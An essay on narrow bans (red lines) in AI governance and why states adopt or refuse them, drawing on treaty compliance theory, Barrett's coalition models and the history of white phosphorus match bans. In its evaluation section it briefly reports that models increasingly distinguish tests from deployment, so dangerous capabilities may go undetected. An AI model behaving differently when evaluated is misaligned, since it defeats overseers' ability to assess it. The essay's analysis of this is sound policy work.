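# Narrow bans on dangerous inputs and capabilities in AI governance, and why states differ in adopting them

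## What a narrow ban is and what it means for a state to adhere

A narrow ban is a rule that forbids one named input, capability or use of a technology and leaves the rest of it lawful. Early in the twentieth century, for example, several governments outlawed the use in matches of white phosphorus, which was poisoning match workers, and people went on buying matches made without it. In artificial intelligence (AI), most such proposals are called "red lines". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site supporting a September 2025 call for such lines, defines them as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviours and uses. Two questions about any such rule are whether it changes what states do and why some states accept it while others refuse.

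### Pauses, licences and promises

A general pause stops work across a whole field. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose one for AI, a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent developers from training dangerously powerful systems by restricting their access to computing power. Every leading AI model needs computing power in bulk, so withholding this single input would halt nearly all frontier AI development. A ban's narrowness is therefore better judged by how much it leaves lawful than by how few things it forbids. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more plainly broad. Its parties would give up developing superintelligence (roughly, AI that far exceeds human ability) "by any means". They would also give up activities that materially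 advance toward it, since nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

A licensing system prohibits an activity until an authority approves it, case by case. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* groups licensing with registration and certification as measures that apply before deployment. Certification might require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given setting. A licensing authority can approve one applicant and refuse another, whereas a ban applies to everyone. The distinction is less clear in AI, because supporters of red lines usually want developers to prove in advance that a system will not cross one, which requires someone to check the proof.

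A voluntary commitment binds only the party that makes it, and that party can withdraw at any time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, and 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds that would trigger measures such as a pause in deployment. Some of these thresholds resemble narrow bans, but the company that sets a threshold can also change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025 and describes risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary.

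### How developers train and test a model

The possible targets of a rule on AI depend on how developers make a model. A model is a network of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, and when the network gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. After enough rounds, the weights hold patterns that no programmer wrote.

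Training an AI model takes large amounts of data (text and images, or genetic sequences for a biological model), specialised chips, and skilled people. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which helps to keep the number of developers small.

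Developers continue to improve a model after this first run by training it further and by letting it use more computing power to work through a problem before it answers. According to the same report, gains in capability have come increasingly from these techniques since January 2025. A rule that counts only the arithmetic in the first run therefore misses a growing share of what makes a model capable. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model a little more on new data of their choosing (fine-tuning), and a developer who has published the weights cannot recall them.

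A model's abilities emerge from training rather than being designed in, so developers have to test for them. In a model evaluation, evaluators set the model tasks and score its answers, sometimes against those of human experts. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which language models troubleshot virology laboratory protocols better than 94% of the experts tested. Making a working weapon takes much more than good advice on a protocol, and the update calls the evidence on biological risk limited and contested.

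The 2026 report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. Tests often overstate what a model can do because they leave out the complications of real tasks. They can also understate it, since models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, and a dangerous capability could go undetected. This is a problem for any ban on a capability, which needs evidence that the capability is absent, because a test that finds nothing is only weak evidence of absence.

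### Input, capability and use

An input is something needed to make the technology. White phosphorus was an input to matches, and chips, computing power and training data are inputs to AI.

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. The treaty ban on lasers that blind permanently is a typical capability ban, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from a Washington think tank, discusses it at some length. The ban depends on what the device can do to an eye, so "dazzlers", which blind only temporarily, remain lawful. For AI, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the product of a series of meetings among AI scientists, proposes that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

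A use is something people do with a system. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it on enemy soldiers. The leading AI example is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports growing support for a rule that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and limit the rest.

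Writers on red lines often speak of forbidden "behaviours" rather than capabilities, but a model can have a capability without showing it in its behaviour. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon behaves as it should but still has the capability to help, which a cleverly worded prompt or fine-tuning may bring out.

The choice of what to ban matters most when all three routes lead to the same danger. Suppose a government fears that an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon.

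A narrow ban could target an input. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, call training data "an essential input" and sort biological data into five tiers. The vast majority falls in the lowest tier, which carries no restrictions. The highest tier covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. They have some evidence that data matter this much. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms including humans, other animals and plants), and the model then did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. It improved on those tasks when other researchers fine-tuned it on the missing sequences.

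That second result supports the idea that the data are an ingredient of the capability, but it also demonstrates that anyone with the weights and the data can add the data back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly treats filtering the training data as insufficient on its own. A serious input ban would have to bind those who hold the data as well as those who train models. Bloomfield and colleagues direct theirs at newly created data that are not yet generally available.

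A capability ban would bind the developer. The IDAIS statement includes one, which says that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Unlike an input ban, such a rule covers a dangerous model whatever data went into it. But it is hard to decide when a model has broken the rule. The World Economic Forum piece concedes that what counts as effective advice on a weapon depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. The ability to troubleshoot a virology protocol is also dual-use, meaning it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, so a developer who removed it altogether would also take it from vaccine researchers.

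A ban on use would apply to people who use an AI model to try to make a biological weapon, without restricting the model itself or vaccine researchers. States already prohibit biological weapons, so the ban would add little beyond naming AI as a means. It would work mainly by punishing people after the fact, which does little to remedy an epidemic.

Governments have not all agreed on what a narrow ban should cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities, with developers having to show that a model has no dangerous ones before it reaches the market. The rules of the twenty jurisdictions do not match this approach well. A government with such rules could agree with a red line in principle but still need to build a pre-market testing system before applying it.

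### From signature to compliance

Adherence covers both a state's acceptance of a ban and its conduct under it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes the steps of acceptance. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's rules. It signals that the state is willing to proceed toward ratification, and it obliges the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A state that never signed can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

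Even a state that has ratified a treaty may not be bound by it yet, because many treaties contain a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty binds no one until a set number of states, sometimes including particular kinds of state, have joined. A state may also enter a reservation, a declaration that excludes or alters a provision for itself, if the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. A treaty with only one prohibition leaves little room for reservations, because a reservation against that prohibition would remove the treaty's substance.

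A government then has to pass national laws and appoint someone to enforce them, because treaties bind states, but companies and laboratories do most of the work that an AI ban would restrict. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, distinguishes this step from compliance, which is conduct that matches the treaty's rule, whatever the reason. National laws make compliance easier but do not amount to it.

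A state can comply with a ban without joining it, because compliance counts "whatever the reason." A state with no AI laboratories would comply with most AI bans without signing anything. States that could do what a ban forbids sometimes hold back too, even when no treaty requires it. CNAS recounts that during the First World War, Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet, whose serrated edge reportedly caused grievous wounds, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one.

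It is at least as common to worry that states will join without complying. According to Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the Soviet Union belonged to the international whaling agreements but systematically falsified its catch data to appear within the quotas. Not every such case is a fraud. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that some governments join knowing they will fall short. They may want foreign assistance, or to pressure their successors into carrying out policies those successors would not otherwise choose.

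### Compliance and effect

The effect of a ban is the difference between what states do under it and what they would have done without it. Raustiala explains that for most of their history, the whaling agreements set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, though the Soviet figures raise doubts about that, and the rules changed almost nothing. Meyer gives a similar example, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which measured reductions against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already fallen sharply by the time it ratified because its economy had collapsed after 1990.

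States write the rules that bind them, so there is always a temptation to agree to what they were going to do anyway and then report full compliance.

A rule can also have an effect while most people break it. Drivers routinely exceed speed limits, yet the limits seem to slow them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months. Raustiala would call this a natural experiment, a case in which one rule changes while most other things stay the same. It was an imperfect one, since most of the fast drivers came from out of state and may have come to drive fast. Analysts of treaties seldom have even an imperfect natural experiment. They usually have to rely on a counterfactual, a reasoned guess at what would have happened without the rule, and any claim that a ban worked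 is only as reliable as that guess.

Even if a ban changes what states do, it might not make the danger much smaller. Simmons uses "effectiveness" for the impact on the underlying problem, such as pollution levels.

### The case for narrowness, and the case against

The main argument for a narrow ban is that it gives up little. Broad restrictions on AI would sacrifice its benefits, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most proposals for general limits therefore plan for when the limits end. A ban on a single thing that few people want can stay in force indefinitely. Narrow bans are also clearer. The CNAS study concludes from past arms control that states do better with simple limits, because each can tell what the others expect of it. It attributes the success of the blinding-laser ban partly to its narrow scope, which does not hamper armies much.

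A clear line may be slightly arbitrary. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* acknowledge that a speed limit could as well be 66 miles per hour as 65, but still defend thresholds in AI law as a way to keep rules narrow. Some AI dangers are easier to define than others. According to the post on the OECD's site, self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions, while "power-seeking" is much harder because the term could also cover a model that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task.

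The same narrowness is also an argument against these bans. A ban on one thing leaves related dangers uncovered and shows developers exactly what to design around. If a law caps the first training run, they can move effort into later refinement, and if it withholds one kind of biological data, they can try to get the capability from another. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their tiers would need revision if models could generalise well enough from limited types of data, and some models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone.

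The superintelligence treaty rejects a narrow ban for a different reason. Its premises are that not even one breakout, by anyone, can be allowed, and that nobody can tell beforehand which step would cause it. If both are right, no precise line is safe. But if people can identify and test for the dangerous step, the argument is much weaker, and the benefits that a broad ban would sacrifice matter more.

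The harder problem for supporters of narrow bans is that a ban states can easily accept may also change little. Armies gave up little under the laser ban because dazzlers offered most of the same benefit as the banned weapons. The World Economic Forum piece seems to take this problem into account. It calls for a red line that is hard enough to comply with that companies must improve their safety engineering, well beyond adding a filter to a model's outputs. Such a line would change more, but a state whose companies had to do that engineering would have more reason to refuse it.

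## How a state weighs whether to join

A state has more reason to refuse a ban the more it would have to give up and the less the danger would hurt it. In *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Sprinz and Vaahtoranta sorted states by these two factors alone, which they called abatement costs and ecological vulnerability because they were writing about pollution. They expected "pushers", which suffer badly from pollution and can stop it cheaply, to push for strict rules. They expected "draggers", which suffer little and would pay a lot to stop it, to resist. "Intermediates" face high harm and high costs, and "bystanders" face little of either.

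The typology concerns how a state negotiates, but a state's costs do not disappear once it has signed. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, extended it to compliance:

| Type | Harm to the state | Cost of stopping | Expected compliance if it joins | Expected compliance if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | High | Low | Full or better | Medium to full |
| Intermediate | High | High | Medium | Low |
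| Bystander | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Dragger | Low | High | None to low | None |

The last two columns are hypotheses. If they are right, a pusher that stays outside a treaty does more than a dragger that signs it. The pusher might stay out because its voters think the rules are too weak, while the dragger might sign only to get money for compliance or a say in later negotiations.

### How well harm and cost predict a state's position

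The two authors tested the typology on the negotiations for two agreements. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions, a cause of acid rain, by at least 30%. On ozone, most states took the positions that the typology predicted from the harm and costs they faced. On acid rain, the typology explained only the pushers well. States in the other three groups mostly did little about sulphur in the 1980s and early 1990s.

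A later test on climate change was less successful. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that Ian Rowlands calculated harm and cost for 24 countries and predicted whether each would be active, passive or resistant. He was right about 11, compared with the eight or so he could have expected from guessing at random among the three categories.

One problem is that the analyst has to draw a line between "high" and "low" states, and where states differ little the line is arbitrary. Harm is also partly a matter of what a government believes. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage it was doing to their own forests. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments act on the harm they perceive. That is surely right, but it makes the explanation harder to test, since an analyst can always say that a state that behaved unexpectedly saw the harm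 differently.

The typology is defended as a first approximation, which seems reasonable. It identifies the most eager states fairly reliably but is much less reliable for other states.

### Why a state might let others do it

The typology also classifies each state separately, but a state that suffers badly from pollution may still prefer that other states clean it up. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty. An agreement therefore lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

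*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives the simplest version of the argument, in which each state either abstains from the harmful activity or carries on. Suppose there are ten identical states. A state loses c = 10 by abstaining, and each abstention gives every state, including the one that abstains, a benefit of b = 3. A state that abstains alone gains 3 and loses 10, so it ends up 7 worse off. If all ten abstain, each gains 30 and loses 10, so each ends up 20 better off. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma because each state does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all abstain than if none do.

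If the states can form a treaty whose members decide together, abstaining is worthwhile for the members only if their number, k, is large enough for kb to be at least c. Three members would each gain 9 and lose 10, so they would not abstain. Four would each gain 12 and lose 10, which leaves them 2 ahead. The stable coalition therefore has four members, and the other six states free-ride, meaning that they benefit without abstaining themselves.

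None of the four members wants to leave, because the other three would then no longer find it worth abstaining, and the state that left would see its gain fall from 2 to 0. No outsider wants to join either, because it already gains 12 without abstaining. As a fifth member it would gain 15 but lose 10 by abstaining, for a net gain of 5. The treaty produces a total gain of 80 across the ten states, compared with 200 if all of them abstained.

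Barrett argues that the states could not credibly threaten to abandon the treaty unless all ten join. Such a threat would give each state a choice between 20 and nothing. But if one state held out, the other nine could still gain 17 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the treaty. The holdout, anticipating this, would expect to get 27 by staying out.

Repeated interaction does not remove the difficulty. In theory, any number of patient states can sustain cooperation by threatening to abandon it forever if one of them cheats. But this threat is not credible either, because once a state had cheated, all of them would gain by forgiving it and cooperating again. Barrett looks for a punishment that the other states would want to carry out. With the numbers used here, such a punishment can sustain full cooperation only if the world contains no more than four states.

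Real states can also choose how much to abstain. A chapter published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through an example of Barrett's in which ten states decide how far to cut their pollution. Only three join the agreement, which raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the states join, so neither three nor four has special significance.

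The inverse relation between the size of the coalition and the gains from cooperation does carry over. Barrett gives a case with b = 1 and c = 149 in which all 150 states can sustain full abstention, but each is only 1 better off. In the ten-state example, raising b from 3 to 6 would shrink the stable coalition from four to two, although full abstention would now be worth 50 to each state. When there is more to gain, fewer members are needed to make abstaining worthwhile, so the other states can stop contributing sooner.

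Near-universal membership does not by itself show that a narrow ban is effective. States may have overcome the temptation to free-ride, or they may have had little at stake. They can also free-ride inside a treaty. Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when states insist on full participation, they may all join but do too little. In a narrow ban, they would probably trim the scope until nobody objects.

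### What a substitute changes

Suppose someone invents a substitute, so that a state loses only 2, instead of 10, by abstaining. A state that abstains alone now gains 3 and loses 2. Abstaining leaves it 1 better off whatever the others do, so all ten states would abstain even without a treaty.

To widen membership, however, the substitute has to bring the cost of abstaining below the benefit that a state gets from its own abstention. If it cut the cost only to 4, a state acting alone would still lose 1, and two members would be enough for each to gain by abstaining. The coalition would shrink from four to two, and the total gain would fall from 80 to 52. I would not expect real states to behave so neatly, but the model suggests that a mediocre substitute does not guarantee wider membership.

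On ozone, the cost did fall that far for some states. According to Barrett, the benefits of banning the chemicals so outweighed the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country followed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasonable substitutes, and benefits large enough to support action by influential states alone, among the reasons the problem was easier than it looked. The treaty may therefore have done little to change what those states did. The difficulty was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to states outside the ban.

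Paying a state to join is one way to deal with uneven costs. If a poorer state still faces a cost of 10, it loses 7 by abstaining, so a payment of slightly more than 7 would persuade it to join. Each of the other states gains only 3 from its abstention, so none would pay that much alone. Three of them could split the payment and still benefit, but each would rather leave it to the others. Barrett finds the same pattern in the Montreal Protocol, where payments turned the problem of cutting rich countries' emissions into one of getting rich countries to pay. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta are more hopeful about payments, at least where the sum is small for the donor and large for the recipient.

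### Trade restrictions and the tipping point

Members can also penalize states that stay out by refusing to trade with them. Suppose each lost trading partner lowers a state's payoff by g = 2, whether or not the state is a member, and abstaining again lowers it by 10. If m of the other nine states are already in, a state that joins loses its trade with the 9 − m outsiders, and a state that stays out loses its trade with the m members. Joining therefore changes a state's payoff by b − c + g(2m − 9), which with these numbers is 4m − 25.

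| Other states already in (m) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payoff from joining | −25 | −13 | −1 | +3 | +11 |

The tipping point lies between six and seven members. Every state prefers to stay out below it and to join above it. The two stable outcomes are that no state joins or that every state joins. If every state joins, each is 20 better off and no trade is lost.

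Going first is risky because a state that joined alone would lose 25. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that when outsiders retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half of the other states. A government that thought each of the others was equally likely to join or stay out would find it safer to stay out.

A minimum participation clause of eight removes the risk of joining a ban with too few other members, because a state that signs gives up nothing until seven others have signed too. Once eight have joined, each member has seven partners and does better by staying than by leaving, and the ninth and tenth states also gain by joining. With only seven members, each would have six partners and would do slightly better outside.

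Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum-participation clauses require. This suggests that the clauses mainly help states coordinate on joining, rather than hold a coalition together through the threat of dissolving it. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) similarly treats the clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate.

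Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for small sums. In one version, a single player could commit the whole group to a game that linked trade to cooperation, and everyone then chose freely whether to cooperate. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point, and those who had voted for it then had to cooperate. When the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups in the first version tried the link, and fewer than half made it work. In the second version, three-quarters of the groups tried it, and those groups succeeded. The participation threshold made attempts rarer and failure much less likely, which matches the logic of the clause, but an experiment on students cannot show how a government facing an election would behave.

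Trade restrictions persuade a state to join only if the trade it would otherwise lose is valuable enough. If a state lost 0.5 instead of 2 for each trading partner cut off, it would still be 2.5 worse off by joining after all nine others had. Members must also be willing to impose the restrictions, which hurt them too. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move abroad. He adds that penalties are fair only against states that would benefit from the ban and want others to bear the burden. A state with no interest in the matter may need compensation first.

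There is some evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions led states to join. Wagner (2016) used the dates on which states ratified the treaty to estimate how much each decision influenced the others. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret his results to mean that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt the treaty, because of the trade restriction.

Almost every product involves emissions, so trade restrictions in a climate agreement would have to cover almost all trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that such restrictions would be credible or legitimate, and recommends separate agreements on individual gases. This reasoning supports narrow bans in general, because a rule about one thing needs to restrict trade only in that thing and the goods made with it. But a small restriction may not cost outsiders enough to persuade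 them to join.

### When the banned thing gives an advantage over rivals

In all these examples, a state that continues the banned activity does so to save money. With weapons and some other technologies, it may also hope to be the only state that still has the banned technology, or fear being the only one without it. Barrett's model does not cover these motives, because it concerns benefits that every state enjoys alike.

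This version of the example adds rivalry. It keeps the good substitute, so abstaining brings a direct loss of only 2, and leaves out trade. A state that keeps the banned thing gains 2 at the expense of each state that has given it up. If m others have joined, a state that joins loses 2 to each of the 9 − m states outside and forgoes a gain of 2 from each of the m states inside. These two losses total 18, so joining changes its payoff by 1 − 18, or −17, however many others have joined. Each new member reduces the first loss by 2 and increases the second by 2. All ten states would still be much better off if they all gave the thing up.

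The result is different if states are motivated only by fear. Suppose a state loses 2 to each rival that keeps the banned thing but would gain nothing from keeping it while others gave it up. Joining then changes its payoff by 1 − 2(9 − m), which is +1 if all nine others join and −1 if one does not. A clause requiring every state to join would be enough to bring about this ban, but a single holdout, or a well-founded suspicion that one member was cheating, could undo it. Each state therefore needs to check that the others are complying, which is awkward when inspections might expose its own secrets.

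A clause alone cannot help where states also want the advantage. States that keep the banned thing must also face a penalty. The FAO chapter uses a two-country example to show that a large enough penalty for breaking an agreement would make cooperation the best choice for both, but no international court can force a state to bear one. Trade losses could serve as the penalty. In the ten-state example, losses of 2 per partner would just outweigh the advantage, and only after all nine other states had joined.

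A ban is easier to sustain when there are few rivals. Barrett shows that two sufficiently patient states can always sustain full cooperation in a repeated prisoners' dilemma, because each can retaliate in kind against a violation and has reason to do so. This assumes that the game continues after a violation. If the first state to break a ban could gain a lead that the other could never reverse, the threat of retaliation would be a weak deterrent. For AI, much therefore depends on whether governments believe that a banned capability would give its first owner a lasting advantage or one that rivals could soon match.

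### Who decides inside the state

The costs and benefits of joining a ban fall on different people within a state. Suppose a ban has a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3 for a country, but one company bears the whole cost while millions of people share the benefit. The country gains overall, but the company has far more reason to lobby than anyone else. *Environmental Policy, Public Interest and Political Market* examined environmental policies in 22 OECD countries and concluded that the influence of pressure groups explained them better than the public interest did.

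Some producers may support a ban because they sell the substitute, and a wider ban gives them a bigger market. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that an interest in selling cleaner technology led countries to favour stricter international rules in both the ozone and the acid rain negotiations.

Governments have to bargain with these groups and with each other at the same time. Downie (2013), in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, uses the political scientist Robert Putnam's account, in which a government tries to satisfy pressures at home while limiting the damage from developments abroad. Ministries and agencies have their own preferences and can form coalitions strong enough to block a policy. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so a minority of senators can block a treaty that most of the country supports.

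In a federal state, the national government may be able to sign a ban but not put it into law if the power to regulate the activity belongs to the provinces. Courts can hinder or help a ban. A producer may ask them to strike it down, while people injured by the product may sue the producer. Those lawsuits make continued production more expensive, so a ban would cost less.

Public campaigns mainly change how much harm people think they face, and their influence on treaties is uncertain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe Yasuko Kawashima's interviews about climate policy in five industrialised countries. In the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, political leaders had pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost, and their own beliefs seem to have mattered more than public concern. Britain responded to pressure from the European Union, and Japan also wanted an active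 international role. A calculation of harm and cost leaves out these influences.

A government may also be willing to join but unable to. Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004) argue that explaining which states ratify environmental treaties requires looking at both immediate politics and the deeper social conditions behind a state's willingness and ability to take part.

Adding domestic causes makes any single case easier to explain, but with enough of them an analyst could explain any outcome after the fact. They are most useful when an analyst can use them to predict what a state will do. For example, an analyst might predict that a country will drop its opposition to a ban if its main producer already sells the substitute.

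### Identical states and known costs

Barrett assumes in his model that all states are alike, which he acknowledges is false. The model therefore does not determine which four of the ten states join, since each would rather be among the six that stay out. The FAO chapter suggests that differences between states ease this problem, because those with the most to gain will join, but that these differences also make the outcome much harder to calculate.

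Differences between states matter even more when trade is involved. Suppose that, in the example with trade restrictions, one state is so large that losing it as a partner lowers a state's payoff by 10 instead of 2. If the large state stays out, joining leaves each of the others worse off, even when all the rest are in. If it joins, five members including it are enough to make joining worthwhile for the next state. An entry-into-force clause based only on the number of members doesn't account for this difference. An AI ban that took effect after eight ratifications could likewise enter into force without any state that has a leading AI company.

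The model also assumes that everyone knows the costs and benefits. In practice each state knows its own costs best, and one that hopes for compensation has a reason to exaggerate them. The size of the danger may be uncertain to all of them. In experiments on climate cooperation, players contribute money to keep their group from crossing a threshold beyond which they all suffer a large loss. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups did not contribute enough to be certain of avoiding that loss. Its findings and earlier results suggest that uncertainty about the threshold may have to fall to somewhere between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value before fear of crossing it produces collective action. Evaluators of AI models are far from locating any dangerous level of capability that precisely.

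## Bans on a single substance: phosphorus matches, CFCs and asbestos

White phosphorus, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and chrysotile asbestos were useful industrial materials that turned out to harm people. White phosphorus largely disappeared from matches, although many states joined the treaty against it late or not at all. Every state has joined the treaty that restricts CFCs. Dozens of countries have banned chrysotile, but since 2006 governments have failed to agree on a much weaker international rule, which would require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent.

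### White phosphorus in matches

Matches tipped with white phosphorus would strike on any rough surface, but the workers who made them breathed the fumes and carried particles to their mouths on their hands. Some developed "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone died. This was usually explained as the poison entering through decayed teeth. Andrews (1910), in *Phosphorus Poisoning in the Match Industry in the United States*, reported on 15 of the country's 16 match factories for the US Bureau of Labor. There, 65% of all workers and 95% of the women worked where the fumes could reach them. One of the most modern factories had records of 40 cases of phossy jaw, and 15 of those workers had lost one or both jaws.

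European governments first tried to make the work safe. They ordered ventilation, dental inspections and separate washrooms, and some limited the share of phosphorus in the paste. Conditions improved, but new cases of poisoning kept appearing. Finland and Denmark had banned the material outright in 1872 and 1874, and Andrews reports no cases there in the 35 years that followed. The safety rules were also expensive to follow, which made a ban more attractive to manufacturers. By 1895, Belgian match makers found their rules so burdensome that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would adopt one too.

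The substitute came from France, where the state owned the match industry and had to compensate sick workers. Its experts found that matches made with phosphorus sesquisulphide would also strike anywhere and did not harm the workers, and France banned white phosphorus in 1897. The president of an American match company put the extra cost of the safe matches at less than 5%. His company had sold them for a while, but the public did not know about the danger and would not pay more, so the company stopped selling them. Andrews concluded that many manufacturers would gladly have switched if the others had too, but competition was too strong for any of them to do so alone.

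A national ban could solve this problem within one country if it also kept out cheaper foreign matches. It did not help exporters, who still had to compete abroad with firms that used white phosphorus. The International Association for Labor Legislation, a group of reformers, therefore secured a conference at Berne in 1906. The resulting treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909), commits its members to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches.

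The import ban applied to matches from both members and non-members. It protected a member's own manufacturers and closed one more market to foreign firms that still used white phosphorus. But it gave foreign governments little reason to join, since a Swedish firm could sell matches made without it in Germany whether or not Sweden was a member.

The Dutch government's treaty database, in Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, gives these dates for some of the 48 states that eventually joined:

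| State | Accepted the treaty | Bound from |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Switzerland | 1907–1908 | January 1912 |
| Britain | December 1908 | December 1913 |
| Spain | October 1909 | October 1914 |
| Italy | July 1910 | July 1915 |
| Norway | July 1914 | July 1919 |
| Sweden | April 1920 | April 1925 |
| Japan | October 1921 | October 1926 |
| Belgium | December 1922 | December 1927 |
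| China | December 1923 | December 1928 |
| United States | Never | Never |

The original signatories had a little over five years between signing the treaty and having to comply with it. A state that joined later got five years from the date it joined, so it had about the same time to convert its factories. (Italy signed in 1906 but missed the ratification deadline, so its date is later.) The drawback was that a state lost nothing by waiting to join. Some governments still acted before the treaty required them to. Britain's ban took effect in January 1910, almost four years early, and China's in June 1925, more than three years early.

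At least four of the first six members had already banned white phosphorus when they signed, so the treaty can't have changed much in their factories. Any effect was probably on exporters. Sweden had forbidden the sale of phosphorus matches at home in 1900 but still let its manufacturers make them for export. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) reports that about 1,100 of Sweden's 5,900 match workers were in phosphorus-match factories in 1901–1905, compared with 600 of 7,200 in 1911–1915. The closing of foreign markets may have caused this decline, but Sweden was also the home of the safety match, which might have displaced the older kind anyway. Sweden banned production and joined the treaty in 1920, when a ban would do much less harm to its match industry.

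Norway had a similar history. Only 88 workers were still exposed by 1904, ten years before it joined the treaty. Belgium joined 27 years after its manufacturers asked for a ban that applied to everyone, and more than ten years after the treaty bound France, Germany and the Netherlands. When support for a ban depends on what other countries do, it can evidently remain conditional for a long time.

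### The American match tax

The United States ended the use of white phosphorus in matches without joining the Berne treaty. In April 1912, Congress passed a tax of two cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches made after 1 July 1913. It also banned imports from that date and exports from a year later. Congress used a tax because its power to forbid manufacturing within a state was doubtful at the time. *White Phosphorus Matches*, a chapter of federal tax law, required any firm that still made them to register, post a bond, keep books and buy a tax stamp for its packages. For oversight, the Berne treaty only required governments to send each other their laws and reports.

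A patent was potentially the largest obstacle to a ban. The Diamond Match Company held the American rights to the substitute, so a ban could have given it the whole market. It had offered in writing to let its competitors use the patent on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus, and it did so. In Britain too, a leading manufacturer, Bryant & May, had an interest in the substitute before the ban. The *Chronology of the global match industry*, compiled by a hobbyist, records that the company bought patent rights to it in 1900.

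The United States could act alone because it traded few matches. Andrews puts its output in 1905 at more than $5.5 million, almost all for domestic use, and its imports at about $200,000. The harm was also domestic, so a country that banned white phosphorus protected its own workers and kept most of the benefit, whereas in Barrett's model a state that stops polluting shares the benefit with every other state. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the eradication to the tax, the investigations that led to it and the availability of a safe alternative. Russia, which also stayed out of the treaty, had taxed phosphorus matches since 1892, and by 1906 only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus.

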